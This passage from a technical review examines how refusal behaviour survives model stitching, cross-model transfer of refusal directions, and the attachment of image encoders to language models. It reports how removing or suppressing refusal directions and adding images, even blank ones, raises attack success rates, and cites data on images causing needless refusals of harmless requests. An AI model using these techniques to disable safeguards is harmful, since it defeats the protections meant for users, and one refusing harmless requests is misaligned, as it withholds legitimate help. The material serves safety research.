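r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_n)) )

Here e(x) is the model's activation for input x, and a₁ to a_n are the anchors. Rotating or rescaling all the activations leaves these cosines unchanged, so two models whose activations differ only in that way produce the same list.

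In one test, a classifier trained to tell good English reviews from bad ones was attached to a Spanish language model. Its F1 score was 43.7 with raw activations and 82.8 with relative representations, compared with 90.1 on the English model. With relative representations on a Japanese model, it scored only 65.7. The method has a serious limitation for joining finished assistants, because the later part must be trained to take lists of similarities as input, and the late layers of an existing assistant have not been.

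*Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) joined whole language models with a linear map trained to predict the next token. The pairs included Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which use different tokenisers. The stitched models had slightly worse test loss than the originals over a range of joining points. The embedding layer was extremely hard to stitch to anything, middle layers were the most compatible, and compatibility fell again towards the output.

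Fluent text from a stitched model is not necessarily accurate. One stitched pair of Pythia models described functional MRI as a way to produce images of the heart, though it is normally used to image the brain. Small Pythia models make such mistakes without stitching too, so the stitch may not be the cause. Baek and colleagues did not measure refusal.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found a cheaper way to fit the map. They ran a smaller and a larger model from the same family on the same web text and recorded the activations h_S and h_L at one layer of each. They then trained a map up, T↑, and a map down, T↓, to minimise

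‖T↑(h_S) − h_L‖² + ‖T↓(h_L) − h_S‖² + α( ‖T↓(T↑(h_S)) − h_S‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(h_L)) − h_L‖² )

Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The first two terms make the translations accurate, and the terms multiplied by α make each map undo the other. The formula doesn't include the models' predictions, so training doesn't need to run the late layers. The table gives the loss on web text.

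| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Small early layers, large late layers | Large early layers, small late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No stitched model performed better than the smaller model in its pair. Putting GPT-2 small's early layers in front of GPT-2 medium's late layers gave almost exactly the same loss as GPT-2 small. For Gemma, the same arrangement had a stitching penalty of 0.92, so its perplexity was about two and a half times the larger model's. Chen and colleagues call the results close to the originals, which is a fair description for GPT-2 but overstates how well the Gemma model performed.

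### Which probes and steering vectors transfer

The same maps can carry a single direction from one model to another, such as the direction used by a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations) or a steering vector (a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations). Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes built from a few interpretable features transferred less well, particularly on code and on identifying languages.

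For steering, Chen and colleagues took the average difference between activations on text in another language and on English text. They then held Gemma's activations at the level typical of the other language while it answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for that language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
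|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The averages don't show the all-or-nothing pattern across languages, with near-perfect transfer for German and almost none for Hungarian. For French, the borrowed vector worked far better in the 9B model than the model's own vector, so a model's own vector is not always a good standard.

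Languages that are common on the web transferred better, probably because of how the map is fitted. If a feature has strength a and is active on a fraction p of tokens, omitting it from the map adds roughly p(1 − p)a² to the squared error. Omitting a feature active on half the tokens therefore adds about 250 times as much error as omitting an equally strong one active on one token in a thousand. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about grammatical features, which are frequent and transferred consistently, whereas features tied to meaning either transferred well or hardly at all. A signal for dangerous requests would be a rare feature of meaning, so a map fitted to web text might well lose it.

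Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the vectors at the last token of a chat prompt but fitted the map on web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Researchers often compute refusal directions at the same position, so those could transfer weakly for the same reason. Fitting the map on chat prompts would be a simple fix.

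### Moving refusal directions between models

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, did fit their maps on chat prompts, about 1,000 general instructions. They aligned 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. If the rows of X hold a source model's activations layer by layer, their estimate of the target model's activations is

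X̂_target = F( α(X) X )

The matrix α(X) mixes the source layers separately for each prompt, and F translates the mixture. Each target layer drew on a band of source layers, and restricting it to the single best one made the alignment worse on every retrieval measure. An ordinary stitch, which passes on one layer's output, may therefore start at a disadvantage.

They transferred a steering vector that suppresses refusal by translating the source model's activations into the target model's space, applying the target's vector there and translating the resulting change back. On three sets of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate more than any rival method of aligning the models' activations. The translation maps had not been fitted to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the result is good evidence that fitting them on ordinary instructions is enough to align at least part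 of the refusal signal.

A probe for wrong answers to trivia questions transferred less well. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was between 0.66 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. Alignments involving Gemma were consistently worse than the rest.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested translation across a larger architectural difference, between transformers and models that process text without attention. Falcon-Mamba, for example, updates a running summary as it reads. They computed the refusal direction in one model as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then translated it with a linear map and removed it from the other model's activations. If the translated direction is the one the target model uses to refuse, the target should stop refusing.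 The table gives the attack success rate for plain harmful requests.

| Source and target | Target intact | Own direction removed | Translated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
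| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The translated direction had a large effect in all six rows. The random control is weaker than it looks because Bosco and Srinivasan first removed any part of the random direction that lay along the target's own refusal direction. The control shows that not every edit breaks refusal, but it doesn't measure how often the map would turn an arbitrary direction into something close to the refusal direction. This could well happen when the prompts used to fit the map differ mainly in whether they are harmful.

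A flexible map might build the target's refusal direction by itself, so they repeated the test with a pure rotation. Removing the rotated Llama direction raised Falcon-Mamba's attack success rate to 44.0 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for a random direction. The result was less clear for RWKV-6, another model without attention, where the rates were 54.7 and 32.3 per cent. In Zamba2, a hybrid, the effect was large in the components that resemble Mamba (93.3 compared with 22.8 per cent) and small in the attention components (16.7 compared with 8.9 per cent).

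A rotation can send any one direction to any other, and is constrained only because the same rotation must fit all the remaining prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's claim that a rotation has no freedom to invent a direction is therefore too strong. Their better evidence comes from kinds of harm that they left out of the fitting. On the hardest of these, a rotated probe from another model had an AUC of 0.75 and the target's own probe 0.78, so both performed relatively poorly on the same material. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of prompts, the AUC fell to 0.33.

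A cleaner design would fit the map without harmful prompts, as *PRISM* (2026) does when it transfers directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family.

Transfer could also help a developer who has few labelled examples for a new model. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, a detector built on a translated direction caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones. A detector built from the same few labels in the target model alone caught 62.8 per cent. The translated direction had no advantage on familiar categories of harm.

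None of these experiments measured refusal in a stitched model. They transferred only a direction or a correction between the two networks, and the target ran all its own layers. The results make it more plausible that a map can carry a harm signal, but they don't show what happens to refusal when half of the network comes from another model.

### Joining safe and unsafe halves

For a stitched model to refuse, its early layers must represent the harm in a request, the map must preserve that signal, and the late layers must respond to it. Suppose the early layers produce a harm signal of strength h, the map keeps a fraction ρ of it, and the late layers multiply what arrives by G. With an invented threshold of 4, the refusal margin is

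m = Gρh − 4

The table uses h = 1 for early layers from a safety-trained model and h = 0.8 for those from an unsafe one, with G = 10 for safe late layers and G = 2 for unsafe ones. The refusal probabilities come from the logistic formula used earlier. All four rows are predictions. The experiments in the last column are related, but none measured refusal in a stitched model.

| Early layers | Late layers | Refusal if ρ = 0.9 | Refusal if ρ = 0.4 | Closest experiment |
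|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 99% | 50% | Mistral and Llama assistants stitched, text loss only |
| Unsafe | Safe | 96% | 31% | Sibling splices with a safe second half |
| Safe | Unsafe | 10% | 4% | Sibling splices with a safe first half |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 7% | 3% | Pretrained Pythia models stitched, text loss only |

The least obvious prediction, in the first row, is that two safe assistants can make an unsafe stitched model if the map loses enough of the harm signal, even if it translates ordinary text well. A developer could not rule this out by testing the two assistants separately.

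The second row assumes that a model without safety training still represents harm, and there is decent evidence for this. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm from the activations of five pretrained Mamba models, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99. Guo and colleagues argued that models whose refusals had collapsed could still recognise harmful requests.

The third row assumes that a harm signal is useless if the late layers don't respond to it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) partly supports this in models that can call software tools. A weak refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls in every model tested, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86, but the signal only partly controlled what the models did. A probe can therefore find a clear refusal signal in a model that still makes the unsafe call.

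Zong and colleagues' splices come closest to testing the mixed cases, because splicing sibling models is the same as stitching them with a translation layer that changes nothing. In the Qwen pair, safe late layers restored more refusals than safe early layers, as the table suggests, but in the Llama pair, safe early layers did better on two of the three tests.

The most likely explanation is that the depth at which a model computes the decision to refuse varies. If the safe model's early layers have already turned "this is harmful" into "decline this" before the join, even unsafe late layers may be able to produce the refusal text. If the join comes earlier, the late layers must compute the decision. An experiment on stitched refusal should therefore vary the depth of the join as well as the parent models.

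A stitching experiment should also control what the translation map learns. A linear map between two models of width 4,096 has nearly 17 million weights, and it can amplify a harm signal as easily as preserve it. If its training data include refusals, the map may supply some of the safety that the late layers lack. Training it on ordinary conversations would reduce this risk. Stitching two unsafe models together with a map trained on the same data would show how much of the refusal came from the map.

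### What a successful stitch proves

A stitched model can refuse as reliably as the safe model that supplied its late layers even if the two parents recognise harm differently. Grant (2025) explains in *Model Alignment Search* that a stitching map may use activation directions that have no effect on the first model's own behaviour, which Grant calls its behavioural null space.

For example, suppose the early model's activation is (u, v), where u encodes the topic of the request and v encodes whether the request is harmful. The model's own late layers use only u, so it answers every request. A stitching map can still send v to the safe model's refusal direction, and the stitched network will then refuse harmful requests. This is useful to a developer who only wants a safe combination, but it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism for refusal.

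Stitching also replaces the whole activation that the late layers would normally receive. The map needs only one workable activation for each correct answer, so it can ignore most of the natural variation in the second model's activations. Grant demonstrated this with small recurrent networks that had to output as many tokens as they had counted. Stitching was almost perfect with a map restricted to two dimensions, while methods that swapped only part of the activation needed about four.

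Grant's correction, called model alignment search, gives each model i its own scaled rotation Q_i, which moves the information that drives behaviour into the first few coordinates. It then replaces only those coordinates:

h_new = Q_i⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_i h_target + D Q_j h_source ]

Here D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, while h_target comes from model i and h_source from model j. After the swap, model i should behave as the source input would require. The rotations must work in both directions between the models, and for swaps between two inputs to the same model. The swaps within a model guard against the null space. In the example, exchanging v between a harmful and a harmless request would leave the early model's answers unchanged, so v would fail the test. Grant reports the score for whichever direction works worst.

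The method's results also differ from CKA's on some networks. Grant compared recurrent networks with small transformers that solve the same counting task by recomputing the count at every step. Their internal states were fairly similar as measured by CKA, but swapping the states between them did not transfer the behaviour.

Grant's experiment most relevant to safety used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others to be non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic models reproduced the expected text more accurately than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic model. Swaps between two non-toxic models were not significantly more accurate than these mixed swaps, so the comparison detected shared toxicity better than shared non-toxicity. The score counted correctly predicted tokens, not refusals.

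Grant acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee the removal of all irrelevant activity, and most of the experiments involve counting. To apply it to refusal, researchers would swap the chosen coordinates between a harmful and a harmless request, both within each model and across the pair, and check whether refusal changes with the swap every time. A parent that never refuses would fail the within-model test, even if its early layers had worked well in a stitched model.

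## Refusal after a vision encoder is attached to a language model

Most stitched networks are experiments, but one kind is in everyday use. Many models that answer questions about pictures join a separately trained image encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful text. Early models of this kind refused far less often when the same content was presented as an image. The gap is smaller in many newer models but has not closed.

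### How the parts fit together

The encoder B turns a picture into a sequence of activation vectors. A small network s, called the connector or projection, converts them to the form the language model expects. The language model A then processes them alongside the embedded words of the prompt, E(text):

output = A( [ s(B(image)), E(text) ] )

The connector feeds the vision encoder's output into the language model before its first layer, so every layer that produces refusals is still present. But those layers may not receive the signal they respond to. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that the data used to align images with text contain few harmful examples, so training does little to make the connector carry a harm signal accurately.

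Developers commonly follow the recipe of the open model LLaVA. They first freeze the language model and train only the connector, then train the language model's weights too, on questions about images. This second stage goes beyond stitching because it changes the language model itself, which is another way refusal can fail. Early models such as InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 left the language model frozen. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* explains that developers moved away from this because unfrozen models handled images better.

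### Separating the two causes

Refusal can fail because multimodal training changed the language model's weights, or because image activations fall outside the region where the model recognises harm. Comparing three refusal rates on matched content helps separate these causes: R₀ for the original language model given text, R_t for the combined model given text, and R_v for the combined model given an image.

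R₀ − R_v = (R₀ − R_t) + (R_t − R_v)

The first bracket measures how much the model's refusal of text requests has weakened, and the second measures the effect of switching to an image. If the language model stayed frozen, the first bracket is zero and the whole loss must come from the image input. If the language model was also trained, the second bracket is ambiguous, because training on image questions may have taught it to comply whenever the input includes an image.

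Xu and colleagues measured all three rates. They collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including blood, pornography, guns and alcohol, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked the models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. The table gives the percentage of harmful inputs for which the model avoided a toxic response, averaged over the seven categories.

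| Combined model | Language model alone, text | Combined model, text | Combined model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen 7B) | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

Almost all of the loss came from switching to images. The InstructBLIP row is the most informative because its language model was frozen. But the test is a poor measure of whether a model gives dangerous help, since describing a photograph of a beer or a kitchen knife is usually harmless. The model also has to recognise the object in an image, whereas a caption names it.

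*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* provides evidence for the other cause. Training all the weights of Llama 2 Chat 7B on the LLaVA data, with unsafe examples removed, raised the attack success rate on text from 6.5 to 26.2 per cent for one set of harmful requests and from 10.9 to 58.1 per cent for jailbreaks. Needless refusals also fell, from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent, so the model had become more compliant in general. Xu and colleagues may have seen so little damage to text refusal because the Mistral and Vicuna models refused less than Llama 2 Chat to begin with, and because captions are an easier test than jailbreaks.

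### When the picture adds nothing

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 1,110 malicious written requests, presented alone or with an image irrelevant to the harm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Request alone | With a caption | With a blank image | With the original photo |
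|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9 | 5.5 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 38.5 | 31.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 5.3 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

A blank image increased unsafe answers about as much as a real one, so the increase can't be explained by a failure to detect dangerous content in the picture. The models could still refuse, because the same weights refused nearly every request without an image. Adding an image made less difference on a second dataset of jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA 7B answered 12.7 per cent unsafely without an image and 21.5 per cent with one.

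These models' language weights could change during training, so the result does not show whether the image activations themselves weakened refusal or the models had learned to comply when an image was present.

### Where image activations land

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained probes on the activations of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, using either an image or its caption. The probes were about 90 per cent accurate on captions in the middle layers, but only about 65 per cent on images, even when trained on images. A probe trained on captions classified about 70 per cent of the unsafe image requests as safe.

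Zou and colleagues describe this as a shift towards the "safe" side. They compared the change in activations from caption to image with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The harm signal itself must also have been weaker or less consistent, because a shift alone cannot explain the weak probes. If an image only added the same vector to every activation, a probe retrained on images would separate safe from unsafe requests as well as before.

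MiniGPT-4, whose language weights were frozen, had an attack success rate of 52.7 per cent for text, 48.0 per cent for generated pictures of the harmful subject and 72.0 per cent for images containing written words. So images can raise the attack success rate even when the language weights are unchanged, but not every image does. In three of the five models that Zou and colleagues tested, generated pictures led to slightly fewer harmful answers than text did.

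Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, used 972 pairs of text and image requests with the same intent, which two other models confirmed for at least 97 per cent of the pairs. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Text | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
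| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

They then tested whether the open models could still refuse when given images. They computed a refusal direction from text and pushed the activations of harmless image requests along it, and the models refused 68 to 92 per cent of these requests. Equally large pushes in the opposite direction or at right angles produced refusals at most 18 per cent of the time. The later layers therefore still respond to the refusal signal learned from text, but harmful image requests often don't produce enough of it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92 per cent of harmful text requests passed the estimated refusal threshold, compared with 43 per cent of harmful image requests.

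Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the direction of the boundary learned from text carried over to images, but they had to estimate a separate threshold for images. Their claim that the boundary remains valid for images is therefore not strictly accurate.

### Correcting the activations

If misplaced activations cause the failure, moving them should restore refusal without retraining the language model. Liu and colleagues estimate the effect of attaching an image by comparing a request's activations with and without a blank one, then undo it:

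h_new = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

With α = 1, this reduced LLaVA 7B's rate of unsafe answers to requests with photos from 61.5 to 3.2 per cent. Its accuracy on a science test fell from 68.0 to 66.1 per cent. The result for blank images is less informative because h_image then equals h_blank, so the formula returns the text-only activation.

Zou and colleagues remove only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction d:

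h_new = h_image − [ (h_image − h_caption) · d / ‖d‖² ] d

This gives the image the same position along d as its caption and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The success rate of attacks on LLaVA using images that contain writing fell from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent, and the model's scores on two tests of visual ability barely changed.

The formula also relies on the caption to judge harm, so a caption that misses the dangerous detail gives the wrong correction. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) shows how this could matter in everyday scenes where the risk often lies in a small visual detail. Replacing those images with captions did not make Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL2.5 safer, and it improved Llama 3.2 Vision by less than five points.

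Both methods did worse when Zhang, Li and colleagues retested them on four models. Average refusal of harmful image requests rose from 38 per cent to 62 or 63 per cent. The two methods and two similar ones lowered average scores on a general test of visual ability by 21 to 32 per cent. These drops are much larger than the original papers reported, although the models and tests were different.

In one version of the same comparison, the researchers trained only the connector, on 200 examples. Average refusal rose from 38 to 71 per cent, while general visual ability fell by about 10 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that the translation into the language model affects refusal, because no language weight changed. But the new connector may have supplied some of the safety itself, like any stitching map trained on refusals.

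MMAligner, the paper's proposed method, trains adapters to push harmful image requests just past the refusal threshold while keeping harmless ones where they were. It raised refusal to 99.8 per cent and reduced visual ability by only about 1 per cent. As with *SafeMERGE*, the ability test is a poor measure of needless refusals. The absolute rates also need caution, because LLaVA refused 0.6 per cent of the 972 image requests in the first experiment but 25.4 per cent of a 772-request subset in this experiment, which is impossible unless the scoring or prompting changed.

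Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also improved safety with the language model frozen. They studied questions that are harmful only in combination with an image. Some failures on such questions may come from poor vision rather than a misplaced harm signal. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in ordinary questions with pictures of the same things, and every model's accuracy fell, by between 4.2 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 47.4 per cent (InternVL2 8B).

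### Images can also cause needless refusals

In some newer models, the shift goes the other way. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that the refusal direction learned from text also works for images in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. But the activations for both safe and unsafe images shifted towards refusal, most clearly in Gemma 3. Strengthening the direction at one layer made that model refuse 96.4 per cent of safe images. The researchers subtracted the average activation for plain coloured images, which removed much of what all images had in common and made safe and unsafe ones easier to tell apart.

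In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed the same tendency in models' behaviour. When they attached the same blank image to harmless requests that sounded sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12 to 63 per cent and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12 to 46 per cent. Both models refused 2 per cent of plainly neutral requests with or without the image. The image also reduced harmful answers to a matched set of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points.

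An image would produce this pattern if it added a constant amount to the refusal margin. Suppose it adds 2.5, and that a sensitive-sounding request starts with a margin of −2 and a neutral one with −8. Under the logistic formula used earlier, the sensitive-sounding request's chance of refusal rises from 12 to 62 per cent, while the neutral one's stays below 1 per cent. In the older LLaVA models, the constant would have to be negative.

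The effect varies by model. A blank image hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, three open models showed no rise in needless refusals, and two open models showed the opposite effect. Needless refusals rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL 8B, which the researchers ran on their own server, so a vendor's external filter cannot fully explain the effect. Tests of vision-language models should therefore count refusals of harmless requests with and without an image, as well as refusals of harmful ones.

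### Models trained on text and images from the start

If attaching the encoder late caused the gap, models that learned from text and images together should not have it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six adapted models with four released as natively multimodal. They started with 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse as text. In one condition, they attached a harmful image to the written request. In another, the text was a neutral question and the harmful content appeared only in the image, as a picture or as written words. The table gives refusal rates for three adapted models and all four native ones.

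| Model | Harmful text alone | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, adapted | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, adapted | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, adapted | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, native | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking, native | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
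| Gemma 4 31B, native | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking, native | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

All four native models also refused less often when the harmful content was in a picture than when it was in text, by between 5 and 69 points. This may be partly because a picture can leave the user's intention unclear. The best native models did about as well as the best adapted ones, and Qwen3.5 9B refused far more often than its thinking variant. Attaching the encoder late is therefore not the only cause of the gap, and probably not the main one in current models.

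Li and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that produce refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text but at most nine for harmful images, with no image neurons in Gemma 4. Disabling Gemma's text neurons lowered its refusal rate for harmful images by 26 points, so even a native model seems to refuse images partly through the neurons it uses to refuse text. The researchers caution that they examined only the language part of each model and that most of the images used to find the neurons came from one dataset.

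None of this isolates the effect of architecture. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that developers can train native models on preferences between safe and unsafe answers to image prompts. A native model may therefore refuse well because of its safety data rather than because it learned from text and images together.

Models that generate images as well as text have a similar gap in their output. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that most of them were safer when producing text than when producing images. GPT-5's attack success rate, for example, was 8.1 per cent for text and 33.0 per cent for images. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained copies of the unified model Janus-Pro to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. When the request used a rare expression for feet, only one of the copies ever refused. The models could still draw feet from the rare expression,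 so their refusals evidently depended on familiar words.
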